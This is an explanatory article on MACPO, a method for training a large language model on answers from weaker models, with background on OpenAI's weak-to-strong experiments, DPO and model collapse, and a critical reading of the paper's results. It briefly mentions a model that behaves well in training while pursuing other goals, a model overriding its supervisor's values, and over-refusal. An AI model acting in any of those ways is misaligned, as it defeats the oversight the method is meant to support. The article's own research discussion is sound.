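# MACPO: training a stronger language model with weaker ones by multi-agent contrastive preference optimization

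## The problem of training a strong model with weak supervision

Multi-agent contrastive preference optimization (MACPO) is a method for training a large language model on answers written by smaller, less capable ones. Lyu, Yan and colleagues (2024) developed it at the University of Amsterdam, Baidu, Shandong University and Leiden University. They claim that when the small models and the large one learn from each other over several rounds, all become more helpful and less harmful, and the large one outscores models trained by earlier methods.

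Researchers try training strong models on the output of weaker ones because they worry about what will happen once models outperform people. Developers currently shape an assistant's behaviour largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the developers then train the assistant to write answers that score highly. This works while people can tell a good answer from a bad one. If an assistant produces a million lines of intricate code, no reviewer can reliably say whether the code follows the instructions or is safe to run. Human labels then become weak supervision, meaning that they still carry some information but many of them are wrong.

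### OpenAI's 2023 experiment

In 2023 nobody had a broadly superhuman model to test this on, so *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) proposed using a small model in place of the human supervisor. The researchers start with a dataset that has gold labels, meaning answers or preferences supplied by human annotators, and split it in half. They fine-tune a small pretrained model, the weak teacher, on the first half. The teacher then labels the second half, making some mistakes, and they fine-tune a much larger pretrained model, the strong student, on those labels. For comparison, they also train the large model on gold labels. Its score is the strong ceiling, the best the student could be expected to reach.

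The measure of success is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{strong student} - \text{weak teacher}}{\text{strong ceiling} - \text{weak teacher}}$$

If the weak teacher scores 60, the ceiling is 80 and the student reaches 70, then PGR is (70 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.5. A student that only matches its teacher gets 0, and one that does worse gets a negative number. When the teacher's score is close to the ceiling, small differences in scores can change PGR a lot, so it helps to look at the raw scores too.

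Burns and colleagues argue that a student can outperform its teacher because a large pretrained model already has most of what the task requires, so the weak labels only have to point to the right task. But the training objective rewards copying the teacher, so with unlimited data, plain fine-tuning on weak labels should lead to perfect imitation and a PGR of zero. In experiments with finite data, which effect was stronger depended heavily on the task.

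The team used pretrained models from the GPT-4 family, spanning seven orders of magnitude in training compute. They tested them on 22 language datasets, covering subjects such as ethics, commonsense reasoning and sentiment, all recast as yes/no questions. Plain fine-tuning recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak teachers, and often more than 50% for the largest students.

Results were more mixed on chess puzzles, where the model has to produce the best next move. PGR was close to zero with the smallest teachers and could exceed 40% when teacher and student were close in size. For a fixed teacher, PGR fell as the student grew, which is a problem for a technique meant for ever stronger students. Passing the labels up through models of intermediate size helped on chess, but only slightly on the language tasks and not at all on reward modelling.

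Results were worst in the third setting, reward modelling. The task was to predict which of two answers a human labeller had preferred, using comparisons from the data that trained ChatGPT's reward models. Students usually recovered roughly 10% of the performance gap and almost never more than 20%, even when the teacher was not much smaller. This task matters most for alignment, because in RLHF the reward model determines which behaviour the assistant learns. Burns and colleagues took the result as evidence that plain RLHF will probably scale poorly to superhuman models, but they did not explain why preferences were so much harder than the language tasks.

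Fine-tuning the student first on the text of the conversations, without the preference labels, raised PGR by about 10 to 20 percentage points. Stopping training at the best moment brought PGR to around 30 to 40%, but finding that moment required the gold labels, so this is a hint of what might be possible and not a usable method.

In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues reported in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that two researchers who spent a week tuning earlier methods reached a PGR of 0.23 on a chat-preference task, while a team of Claude agents reached 0.97. The models in these experiments were small, and one of the agents' best methods gave no significant gain on a production model.

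### The confidence loss

Plain fine-tuning pulls the student towards the teacher's mistakes, and the effect shows up during training. In reward-modelling runs with a large gap between teacher and student, accuracy against the gold labels often rose at first and then dropped before the student had gone through the data even once. Burns and colleagues therefore added a term that strengthens the student's own predictions, even where they contradict the weak label. The auxiliary confidence loss is

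$$L_{\text{conf}} = (1-\alpha)\,\text{CE}\big(f(x), f_w(x)\big) + \alpha\,\text{CE}\big(f(x), \hat{f}_t(x)\big)$$

Here $f(x)$ is the student's probability of "yes" on input $x$, and $f_w(x)$ is the weak teacher's. $\hat{f}_t(x)$ is the student's prediction rounded to 1 if it exceeds a threshold $t$ and to 0 otherwise. CE is cross-entropy, a penalty that is smallest when the student's probability matches the target. The weight $\alpha$ sets how much the student's rounded prediction counts. It rises from 0 to 0.5 over the first fifth of training, or to 0.75 for the largest students.

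Suppose the teacher assigns "yes" a probability of 0.3 and the student assigns it 0.8, which is above the threshold. Training on the weak label alone moves the student towards 0.3. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the effective target becomes 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.65, so the student can keep answering "yes".

On the language tasks, this worked very well in the hardest case, with the smallest teacher and the largest student, where it raised median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. For smaller students it did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning, and on some datasets it had little effect or lowered the score. It also failed on the task that most needed help. OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), the public summary of the work, states that the method "still doesn't work on ChatGPT preference data".

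Later experiments on open models suggest that the confidence loss's gains are less dependable than the headline figure. Lang, Huang and Li (2025), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on labels from GPT-2. The confidence loss raised PGR from 46% to 61% on SciQ, a set of science questions. On BoolQ, which asks yes/no questions about a passage, it lowered PGR from 4% to −11%, with the student scoring 62.2%, below its teacher's 64.9%. With a better teacher, the loss raised PGR on BoolQ from 18% to 33%. Plausibly, a very poor teacher leaves the student with poor early predictions, which the loss then reinforces. The research group EleutherAI tried several modifications of weak-to-strong training across 21 language datasets, and only a variant of the confidence loss showed possible signs of consistent improvement.

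### How far the analogy with human supervisors holds

Burns and colleagues acknowledge that a small model differs from a human supervisor. Their first concern is that future models will probably be very good at predicting what humans would say, including their errors, whereas the large models in the experiment were surprisingly bad at reproducing the errors of small ones. Larger students agreed less with their teachers' mistakes. This favored the experiment and may not hold for future models.

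They tested an extreme version of the worry by adding the weak teacher's answer to every question, so that the student could easily copy it. Average PGR fell to 0.002, from around 0.2 on the original tasks. With the confidence loss, it fell to 0.046, from around 0.8. This is probably the paper's strongest evidence against the hope that strong models will avoid copying their supervisors' errors by default. In a related test, label sets with the same accuracy but different kinds of errors led to very different outcomes, so even a good estimate of how often human supervisors err would not be enough to predict how well a student learns from them.

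The other main concern is leakage, because human-written text already contains human-level answers to many of the test questions. This may make human-level ability unusually easy to bring out, and there would be no such examples of superhuman ability. A small vision experiment suggests that leakage is not the whole explanation. AlexNet, an old image classifier with 56.6% accuracy, supervised a classifier built on the features of a newer vision model pretrained without class labels. The student reached 64.2% against a ceiling of 74.9%, a PGR of about 42%.

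The wider plan also assumes that the pretrained model is not already deceptive, in the sense of behaving well in training while pursuing other goals. Burns and colleagues call their methods proofs of concept and do not recommend deploying them.

PGR is also an awkward target because it rewards the student for departing from its supervisor toward the gold label. That is desirable when the supervisor has made a factual mistake. But when the supervisor's label expresses what the supervisor actually values, a model that confidently overrides it is more like a failure than a success. Gold labels distinguish the two cases in the experiment, but there will be none for tasks that no human can judge.

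### Supervised fine-tuning and DPO

MACPO relies on two standard training steps. The simpler is supervised fine-tuning, which shows the model a question and an answer and adjusts it so that the answer becomes more probable. For a question $x$ and an answer $y$ made up of tokens (words or pieces of words), the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sft}} = -\sum_{j=1}^{|y|} \log P_{\pi_\theta}\big(y_j \mid y_{<j}, x\big)$$

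where $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\theta$ stands for its adjustable parameters, $y_j$ is the $j$-th token, $y_{<j}$ is everything before it, and $|y|$ is the length of the answer. The loss shrinks as the model gives each correct next token a higher probability. Fine-tuning of this kind can only say "write like this". When the example answers come from a weak teacher, the student learns their faults along with their merits.

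Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of answers instead. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, devised it as a simpler substitute for RLHF, with no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning. For an answer $y$ to a question $x$, let $\rho(y)$ be the probability under the model in training divided by the probability under a reference model:

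$$\rho(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The loss is then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{dpo}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho(y_w) - \beta \log \rho(y_l)\big)\Big]$$

Each item in the dataset $\mathcal{D}$ contains a question $x$, a preferred answer $y_w$ (the winner) and a rejected answer $y_l$ (the loser), and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all items. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy, usually of the model after supervised fine-tuning. The ratio $\rho(y)$ therefore measures how much more or less likely an answer has become since DPO began. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A larger constant $\beta$ keeps the model closer to the reference during training.

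The formula follows from the goal of RLHF, which is to maximise reward minus a penalty, weighted by $\beta$, for moving away from the reference model. The best possible model for a reward $r$ satisfies

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

where $Z(x)$ is a normalising term that depends only on the question and is very expensive to compute. Rafailov and colleagues also adopt the Bradley–Terry model of preference, in which the probability that a person prefers one answer to another is $\sigma$ of the difference between their rewards. Subtracting one reward from the other cancels $Z(x)$, and what remains is the expression inside the DPO loss. The language model's own probabilities do the job of the reward model.

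At the start, both ratios equal 1, so the difference is zero and the loss is −log 0.5, about 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, then with $\beta = 0.1$ the loss falls to about 0.63. Pairs that the model ranks in the wrong order get the most weight in each update. The loss depends only on the difference between the two terms, so it can fall even while the preferred answer becomes less likely, if the rejected answer's probability drops faster. Lyu and colleagues guard against this by adding some of the supervised fine-tuning loss on the preferred answer.

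### From labels to free text

The confidence loss is poorly suited to this kind of training. It needs a short list of possible labels, a probability for each, and a threshold, which Burns and colleagues set so that exactly half of each batch counts as "yes". They note that this balancing is practical only with a small number of classes. An assistant that has to be helpful and harmless writes whole paragraphs instead of choosing from a short list of labels, so Lyu and colleagues had to adapt the loss before they could use it as a baseline.

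The paper's other objection, which would hold even for classification, is that the weak teacher stays frozen, so its labels never improve, and nothing in the loss pushes the student away from bad answers. DPO does discourage bad answers, but it needs a preferred and a rejected answer for every question, and in the original method people choose between them. The weak-to-strong setting rules that out by design. MACPO tries to get both answers from the models themselves. Each model's preferred answers come from the other model in the teacher–student pair, and its rejected answers come from a copy of itself that has been taught to answer badly.

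## How MACPO trains the teachers and the student

Lyu and colleagues avoid training the student on its own good answers because they expect a model that keeps doing this to collapse, meaning that its score starts to fall as the rounds go on. Self-rewarding training, a competing method, does work this way. A single model writes several answers to each question, grades them and learns to prefer the best to the worst, and the updated model then repeats the process. This is simpler than MACPO because it needs no weak teachers.

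### Collapse from self-generated data

Their main evidence is a well-known experiment from outside alignment research. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia text, used it to generate a dataset of the same size, trained the next model on that dataset, and repeated this for several generations. They tracked perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is on average as uncertain about each token as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely ones. Fine-tuning on the real articles had cut perplexity on that kind of text from 115 to 34, but models trained on generated text had higher perplexity. Their output also drifted towards text that the original model rated as very likely, along with some strange text that it would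 never have produced. When each generation's training data included a random 10% of the real data, the damage was minor.

This supports MACPO only indirectly. Each model in the experiment learned from its predecessor's output, and Shumailov and colleagues blame "indiscriminately learning from data produced by other models", not a model's own text in particular. Real human data helped, but MACPO uses no human answers once its rounds begin.

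The word "collapse" also has several meanings. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions of model collapse in the research literature, including rising error on real data, shrinking variety and the loss of rare cases. Many prominent results are based on the assumption that developers discard all earlier data after each generation. None of the eight definitions refers to a falling preference score, which is what collapse means in MACPO, so a model could collapse in that sense without meeting any of the eight definitions, or the reverse.

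Studies of repeated DPO are more relevant. In the experiments of *TPMM-DPO* (2026), plain iterative DPO reached a win rate of 28.7% against GPT-4.1-nano in the second round but fell to 23.4% in the third, so the problem is real. *TPMM-DPO* addresses it by using a weighted blend of the models from earlier rounds as the reference model, without changing the source of the good answers. With that change, the win rate kept rising, to 38.8% in the third round.

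*Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) offers an explanation of why self-rewarding stalls. As the model improves, its best and worst answers become more alike. The DPO update depends on the difference between them, so the update shrinks towards zero and the model stops learning. Part of the proposed fix is to take the rejected answers from the initial model, which keeps them distinctly worse. If this explanation is right, the choice of bad answers matters at least as much as the choice of good ones, and the frozen negative agents may account for much of the improvement that the MACPO paper attributes to learning from other models.

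Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2025), in *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?*, found that learning from other models can expose a model to concepts missing from its own training data, but can also make the models perform more alike on the tasks they share. The models they studied keep some of their original human data at every update, which is a gentler setting than MACPO's.

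### The starting models

In the main experiments, the weak teachers are Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, and the strong student is Llama 2 70B (B stands for billion parameters). All four begin as base models, which have learned to predict text but not to behave as assistants. Lyu and colleagues make a positive and a negative version of each, for eight models in total. They call these models "agents", but the models only generate answers that become training data, and don't exchange messages or use tools.

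Lyu and colleagues split the human-annotated dataset, in which each question has a good answer and a bad one, into two equal halves. They fine-tune each small base model on the good answers in the first half to get a positive teacher, and separately on the bad answers in that half to get a negative teacher. They keep only the questions from the second half.

The positive teachers now answer the second-half questions, and training the 70-billion-parameter base model on one teacher's answers produces the positive student. At this point, it is the same kind of student as in OpenAI's plain fine-tuning experiment. Training on one negative teacher's answers produces the negative student in the same way.

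| Model | Learns at the start from | Changes later? |
|---|---|---|
| Positive teachers | Gold good answers, first half | Every round |
| Negative teachers | Gold bad answers, first half | Never |
| Positive student | One positive teacher's answers, second half | Every round |
| Negative student | One negative teacher's answers, second half | Never |

So the student never trains on a gold answer, good or bad. But the method does use gold bad answers, which plain fine-tuning on good answers ignores. In the analogy with human supervisors, this assumes that people can supply examples of both good and bad behaviour, at least on questions they understand, and that a strong model will learn from them what its own bad behaviour looks like.

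MACPO trains a bad copy of every model instead of using the negative teachers' bad answers for all of them. Lyu and colleagues hypothesise that models of different sizes and origins differ in their knowledge and therefore make different mistakes. If a 7-billion-parameter model writes a clumsy, confused answer, the student would probably never have written it, so training the student to avoid it teaches little. A bad answer from a copy of the student is closer to a mistake the student might actually make. Machine-learning researchers call such examples hard negatives.

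The negative copies stay frozen while the positive models improve, which keeps the two kinds of answer distinct. But after a round or two, the student may have almost stopped giving the kind of answer its negative copy writes, so the negatives are no longer as hard. DPO would normally give such pairs little weight. However, if the reference model is the student at the start of each round, as the paper seems to imply, every pair starts the round with equal weight, including pairs the student can no longer learn from.

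A fixed source of bad answers can also magnify side effects. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) studies a similar loop, in which the preferred answers come from the latest model and the rejected ones always come from the initial model. When each cycle continued training from the latest model, two of the traits studied grew stronger from cycle to cycle, in some runs to an extreme. MACPO also continues from the latest model, although its preferred answers come by way of another model. If the good answers tend to be longer than the bad ones, for example, repeated rounds could plausibly make the models increasingly long-winded.

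### One round of training

Lyu and colleagues run three rounds, all on the questions from the second half of the data. Each round goes as follows:

1. Every positive teacher answers every question.
2. For each question, the algorithm computes the student's perplexity on each teacher's answer and keeps the answer with the lowest. This is the good answer.
3. The negative student answers the same question. This is the bad answer.
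4. The positive student trains on all these pairs.
5. The updated student answers every question, and its answers become the good examples for all the teachers.
6. Each negative teacher supplies bad answers for its own positive counterpart, and each positive teacher trains on the resulting pairs.

The next round starts with the improved teachers answering the questions again. When there is only one teacher, the algorithm skips the perplexity filter because there is nothing to choose between.

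Lyu and colleagues filter only the teachers' answers, because they expect these to contain mistakes. The teachers learn from all of the student's answers without filtering.

MACPO has no reward model or judge to check that the good answer is better than the bad one. It labels answers good or bad only by which model wrote them. Sometimes a negative student gives a sensible answer, and sometimes all three teachers get the question wrong. DPO then pushes the student in the wrong direction. The method can tolerate some wrong labels, as long as the labels are right much more often than not. It is still weak supervision, and it now has noise in the bad answers as well as the good ones.

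The loss for every update, for teachers and student alike, combines DPO with supervised fine-tuning on the good answer:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{po}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{dpo}} + \gamma\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{sft}}, \qquad \gamma = 0.2$$

The second term helps keep the good answer from becoming less likely, and Lyu and colleagues chose its weight of 0.2 in pilot experiments. They make three passes over the data when creating the starting models but only one in each round, at a fifth of the learning rate. They also use LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged, making it feasible to train a 70-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs.

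The student accounts for most of the time spent generating answers. A small model needs about 5 minutes to answer all the questions and the large one about 2 hours, so adding teachers adds little time. In the paper's count, each round requires one set of answers from each of the three positive teachers and one from the positive student. This count excludes the negative agents, presumably because a frozen model can write its bad answers once for reuse in later rounds. Self-rewarding, by comparison, samples the 70-billion-parameter model twice in each round.

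### One question worked through

Suppose one of the questions is how to get red wine out of a white cotton shirt. All the answers and numbers in this example are invented. The three teachers reply, and the algorithm computes the student's perplexity on each reply:

| Teacher | Answer | Student's perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Wine is hard to remove, but you could try washing it. | 13.1 |
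| Mistral 7B | Soak it in cold water and white vinegar, then wash it. | 12.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | Blot the stain, cover it with salt for ten minutes, then rinse it in cold water and wash the shirt. | 11.2 |

The Llama 3 answer has the lowest perplexity, so it becomes the good answer. That is a good choice here, but the algorithm would have chosen the vague first answer if it had a perplexity of 11.0. The Llama 3 answer forms a preference pair with the negative student's reply, "Who cares? Just buy a new shirt."

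Suppose the good answer is 25 tokens long. At a perplexity of 11.2, the student gives it a log-probability of −25 × ln 11.2, or about −60.4. Suppose the bad answer has a log-probability of −20. Before the update, the DPO loss has its usual starting value of about 0.693.

After a pass through the data, suppose the good answer's log-probability has risen by 3 to −57.4 and the bad answer's has fallen by 5 to −25. The paper doesn't give the value of β. The default in LLaMA Factory, the open-source software that Lyu and colleagues used for training, is 0.1. With that value,

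$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{dpo}} = -\log \sigma\big(0.1 \times 3 - 0.1 \times (-5)\big) = -\log \sigma(0.8) \approx 0.371$$

The size of the fine-tuning term depends on whether the software averages or sums the loss over tokens. If it averages, which is common, the term contributes 0.2 × 60.4 / 25 ≈ 0.483 before the update and 0.459 after it, so the combined loss falls from about 1.18 to 0.83. The formula in the paper sums over tokens, in which case the term would start at about 12.1 and be much larger than the DPO loss.

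At the start of the round, DPO pushes up the good answer's log-probability with a strength of 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. The fine-tuning term adds a push of 0.2 if the software sums over tokens, but only 0.2 / 25 = 0.008 for a 25-token answer if it averages. With summing, MACPO would raise the good answer's probability mainly through imitation and less through the contrast between good and bad answers.

MACPO then trains the teachers. Suppose the updated student answers the question again and adds a warning not to rub the stain. All three teachers use this as the good answer, but each gets its bad answer from its own negative copy. Mistral's negative copy might recommend scrubbing with hot water, while Llama 3's might recommend a dangerous mix of cleaning products. Each teacher learns to favour the student's answer over the bad one.

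Since all the teachers copy the same answer, they will probably become more similar over time. Vu and colleagues describe this homogenising effect, which undermines the purpose of having several teachers, namely to offer the student a variety of answers. The teachers still differ in pretraining, but all three positive teachers start by learning the same gold answers and then learn from the same student.

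### Problems with the paper's description

The formula for perplexity contains an error. As printed in the paper, it is

$$\text{ppl} = \sqrt[n]{\frac{1}{\sum_{m} P(y_m \mid y_{<m}, x)}}$$

where $n$ should be the number of tokens in the answer. The standard definition has a product in place of the sum:

$$\text{ppl} = \sqrt[n]{\frac{1}{\prod_{m} P(y_m \mid y_{<m}, x)}}$$

For an answer of two tokens with probabilities 0.5 and 0.125, the product is 1/16, so the perplexity is the square root of 16, which is 4. The printed formula uses the sum instead of the product and gives about 1.26. On an answer of ordinary length, it would usually give a number just below 1, but perplexity can't be less than 1. Lyu and colleagues report perplexities of around 10 to 12, so they almost certainly used the standard definition and the sum is a misprint.

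A more substantive discrepancy is which version of the student the teachers learn from. In the main text, each round's models learn from data that the previous round's teachers and student created. In Algorithm 1, the student trains first and the teachers then learn from the updated student, which is the order given above. The difference is largest in round one, where the teachers would learn from a student that has only imitated one of them if the main text is right, but from one that has already been through a round of preference training if Algorithm 1 is. Anyone trying to reproduce the results would have to check the released code.

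The perplexity filter is also in tension with the idea behind MACPO, which is that each model improves by learning from *unfamiliar* good answers. Low perplexity means that a text is familiar to the student, so the filter picks the most familiar of the available answers. In the experiment by Shumailov and colleagues, a build-up of low-perplexity text was a sign of collapse.

In reply, Lyu and colleagues report the student's perplexity on a random sample of 100 answers to helpfulness questions. It averaged 9.80 on the student's own answers, 11.87 on the Llama 3 teacher's, 11.95 on the Mistral teacher's and 12.00 on the Llama 2 teacher's. They argue that all the teachers' answers are unfamiliar compared with the student's own, and that the filter only removes the noisiest of them. Consistent with this, the Llama 3 teacher, with the lowest perplexity of the three, got the highest score from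 a reward model, and the Llama 2 teacher, with the highest perplexity, got the lowest score.

The reply is coherent, but the evidence for it is weak. The three teachers differ by only 0.13, and with three teachers the two rankings would match by chance one time in six. The figures are also averages for whole models, while the filter compares individual answers to the same question. The student's own answers had the lowest perplexity and got the lowest reward, so low perplexity can't be a sign of quality in general. At best, it helps to choose among answers that are already unfamiliar enough.

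Perplexity might also favour one teacher for a more mundane reason. Before the first round, the student learned from one teacher's answers to these same questions, which should make that teacher's writing more familiar to it, whether or not the writing is good. The filter does seem to help, since the student scored lower when Lyu and colleagues replaced it with a random choice, but it isn't clear that it helps for the reason they give.

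## What the authors' experiments found

After three rounds of MACPO, the Llama 2 70B student outscored models that Lyu and colleagues trained with six other methods, and human judges clearly preferred its answers. The paper lacks some of the comparisons needed to determine how much of this improvement is weak-to-strong generalization.

### Data and baselines

The questions come from two public datasets. Anthropic's HH-RLHF contains pairs of conversations between people and a language model, marked to show which one a human annotator preferred. Lyu and colleagues treat its helpfulness and harmlessness subsets as separate datasets, HH-Helpful and HH-Harmless. PKU-SafeRLHF has similar pairs and also records whether each preferred answer is safe. They kept only the items whose preferred answer is safe. From each of the three datasets they took 10,000 items for training, split into 5,000 for the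 teachers and 5,000 questions for the student. They tested on 2,000 further items from each HH-RLHF subset and 1,000 from PKU-SafeRLHF.

In HH-RLHF, the gold answer is whichever of two machine-written answers a person preferred. It can be mediocre, so a model could improve on it.

The authors seem to have trained a new set of models for each dataset. If so, the HH-RLHF results don't show that one model can be both helpful and harmless. A model trained only for harmlessness could do well on harmlessness by refusing too much.

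All six baselines train the same 70-billion-parameter model:

- **Naive fine-tuning:** the student copies a weak teacher's answers, as in OpenAI's basic experiment.
- **Adapted confidence loss:** the student trains on a mixture of the teacher's answers and its own.
- **RLAIF** (reinforcement learning from AI feedback): the Llama 2 7B teacher grades candidate answers, and the student learns from the resulting pairs through DPO.
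- **RLCD** (reinforcement learning from contrast distillation): the original base model answers each question twice, once with a prompt that encourages good behaviour and once with a prompt that encourages bad behaviour. The student learns to prefer the first answer.
- **SPIN** (self-play fine-tuning): the student learns to prefer a teacher's answer to its own.
- **Self-rewarding:** the student learns from its own answers, two per question, and its own grades.

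The adapted confidence loss lacks the threshold and adjustable weight of OpenAI's original, so its results here are weak evidence of how well OpenAI's idea works.

### Reward-model scores

The main measure is the score from OpenAssistant's *Pythia 6.9B Based Reward Model*. Lyu and colleagues follow *Preference Ranking Optimization for Human Alignment* (2023) in converting each raw score to a scale from 0 to 100, where 50 corresponds to a raw score of zero. The converted scores are not percentages of good answers. The table gives first-round results for RLAIF and RLCD, and results from the round with the best average for SPIN and self-rewarding.

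| Method | Average | HH-Helpful | HH-Harmless | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted confidence loss | 49.07 | 37.09 | 59.29 | 50.83 |
| Naive fine-tuning | 49.41 | 38.30 | 58.49 | 51.44 |
| SPIN, round 1 | 51.62 | 40.71 | 58.63 | 55.52 |
| RLAIF | 53.61 | 45.26 | 56.37 | 59.21 |
| RLCD | 55.26 | 52.77 | 59.23 | 53.77 |
| Self-rewarding, round 2 | 56.57 | 51.79 | 57.77 | 60.14 |
| MACPO, round 1 | 59.47 | 58.06 | 59.20 | 61.16 |
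| MACPO, round 2 | 67.35 | 69.08 | 69.55 | 63.43 |
| MACPO, round 3 | 67.85 | 69.81 | 70.25 | 63.49 |

MACPO's average score was 11.3 points higher than the best baseline's. Training RLAIF and RLCD for two more rounds barely changed their averages, so less training alone doesn't explain the baselines' lower scores.

Most of the lead appears in the second round. After the first, RLCD and the adapted confidence loss score slightly higher than MACPO on harmlessness. MACPO's harmlessness score then rises by more than 10 points in the second round, and the paper doesn't explain why. The third round adds only half a point to the average and 0.06 on PKU-SafeRLHF. That is consistent with the claim that MACPO keeps improving for three rounds, but the student may have levelled off, and Lyu and colleagues didn't run a fourth round. They also give one score per method and don't report how much scores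 vary between training runs, which makes half-point changes hard to interpret but hardly matters for a lead of 11 points.

The reward model isn't fully independent of the training data. OpenAssistant trained it on a mix that included a tenth of Anthropic's RLHF data, so it may have seen some of the test questions. It also learned to give low scores to the kind of answer that Anthropic's annotators rejected. MACPO trains its negative teachers to write that kind of answer, and then trains the other models to avoid it. None of the baselines trains on the rejected answers, so the measure may favour MACPO somewhat. PKU-SafeRLHF isn't in the reward model's training mix, and there MACPO's lead over the best baseline is only about 3 points, compared with 11 on HH-Harmless and more than 16 on HH-Helpful. PKU-SafeRLHF may just leave less room for improvement, but a smaller lead there is also what one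 would expect if the overlap helped MACPO on the other two datasets.

The reward model is also about the same size as the weak teachers, so it could miss improvements that only a stronger model or an expert would notice. Such models are imprecise even on familiar data. Annotators disagree so often on HH-RLHF that reward models reach only about 60 to 70% accuracy on its labels.

### Comparisons by GPT-4o and by people

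Lyu and colleagues also had GPT-4o compare the answers to 100 questions from each test set. It rated each pair in both orders to cancel any preference for the answer shown first. People with undergraduate degrees compared MACPO with the best baseline of each type, again on 100 questions from each test set. The figures are MACPO's percentages of wins, ties and losses.

| MACPO against | Judge | HH-Helpful | HH-Harmless | PKU-SafeRLHF |
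|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCD | GPT-4o | 69 / 16 / 15 | 66 / 12 / 22 | 67 / 25 / 8 |
| RLCD | People | 74 / 14 / 12 | 50 / 27 / 23 | 80 / 15 / 5 |
| Self-rewarding | GPT-4o | 77 / 13 / 10 | 72 / 16 / 12 | 44 / 38 / 18 |
| Self-rewarding | People | 80 / 9 / 11 | 66 / 15 / 19 | 56 / 28 / 16 |
| Adapted confidence loss | GPT-4o | 87 / 10 / 3 | 80 / 13 / 7 | 76 / 21 / 3 |
| Adapted confidence loss | People | 91 / 6 / 3 | 69 / 17 / 14 | 90 / 9 / 1 |

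The human comparisons are the best evidence in the paper that MACPO improves the answers. They don't depend on the reward model, and the margins are too large to be explained by the choice of questions. People also found differences as large as GPT-4o did, although human and model judges don't always agree. When *Preference Ranking Optimization for Human Alignment* compared a trained model's answers with the preferred answers in HH-RLHF, GPT-4 favoured the model's answers by 55% to 41%, while people called more than half of the pairs ties and otherwise split almost evenly. The MACPO paper doesn't report how many people judged each pair or how often they agreed.

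Longer answers could explain part of the preference for MACPO. To judge helpfulness, Lyu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to "rate the harmlessness, helpfulness, and level of detail" of each answer, and they neither report answer lengths nor correct for them. When asked whether Bali is an interesting place to visit, the RLAIF model replies in 14 words, the RLCD model in 19, and MACPO's student in more than 100, describing beaches, temples and local dishes. Many people would find the longer answer more helpful, but a student could learn to write longer answers without getting better at judging what is true or useful.

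Reward models can also favor longer answers. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) examined the Chinese test examples where its reward model disagreed most with people. The model gave higher scores to notably longer answers, even though they contained fabricated facts. The MACPO experiments used a different reward model, so this shows only that the risk is real. It would be easy to check by comparing MACPO with the baselines on answers of similar length, or by telling the RLCD model to write more.

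Length is a less convincing explanation for the harmlessness results, which look like a real change in behaviour. The prompt for judging harmlessness doesn't mention detail, and in the paper's example the safer answer isn't the longest. When asked for the cruellest thing one could say to someone, the naively fine-tuned model gives an insult. The RLAIF model gives a long list of hurtful remarks, with a warning not to use them. MACPO's student offers no insult and explains in three sentences why such language does harm.

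MACPO's advantage in helpfulness is much less clear on broader questions. Lyu and colleagues tested the models trained for helpfulness on MT-Bench, a set of questions on subjects such as writing, reasoning, mathematics and coding, whose answers GPT-4 scores from 1 to 10. MACPO scored 4.63, RLCD 4.59, self-rewarding 3.69 and naive fine-tuning 2.11. The researchers present this as evidence that MACPO generalizes to other tasks, and it does compared with most of the baselines. But its lead over RLCD, which was more than 16 points on HH-Helpful, is a negligible 0.04 on MT-Bench.

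### Which parts of the method matter

To find out where the gains come from, Lyu and colleagues removed or changed one component at a time.

When the student learned from its own good answers instead of the teachers', its scores fell from the second round on. This is the most direct support for the idea that a student should learn from other models. The student also did much worse when the bad answers came from the negative teachers instead of its own negative copy, as the argument about hard negatives predicts. Freezing the teachers after their initial training lowered the student's scores too, so the student seems to benefit from teachers that improve.

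MACPO kept most of its lead over the baselines when a random choice of teacher replaced the perplexity filter, which is reassuring because the argument for the filter is weak. The average without the filter was 55.35 after the first round, 64.63 after the second and 64.50 after the third, which is still well above every baseline. After the third round, the filter added only about 2 points on HH-Helpful and almost nothing on PKU-SafeRLHF, but nearly 8 points on HH-Harmless.

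The number of teachers also mattered. With one teacher, the student's scores started to fall after the second round on all three datasets, while with three they kept rising. Lyu and colleagues attribute this to the greater variety of good answers. However, adding teachers also changes which models teach, and the filter operates only when there is more than one teacher. Testing three copies of the same teacher, or three different teachers with a random choice between them, would help separate these effects.

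The one-teacher result fits poorly with the paper's account of collapse. That student learned from another model's good answers and avoided its own bad ones, as in MACPO, and its scores still fell. The SPIN results fit even less well. SPIN had by far the largest fall in the main comparison, from 51.62 to 46.02 on average and from 55.52 to 40.97 on PKU-SafeRLHF. Lyu and colleagues attribute this to training on self-generated data, but in their version of SPIN the preferred answers come from the weak teachers, and the only self-generated answers are the rejected ones, which the student learns to avoid.

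SPIN rejects whatever the student currently writes, good or bad, while MACPO rejects answers from a copy trained to behave badly. If the student already writes better answers than its teacher, SPIN trains it to prefer the worse ones. That would explain the fall even if familiarity played no part.

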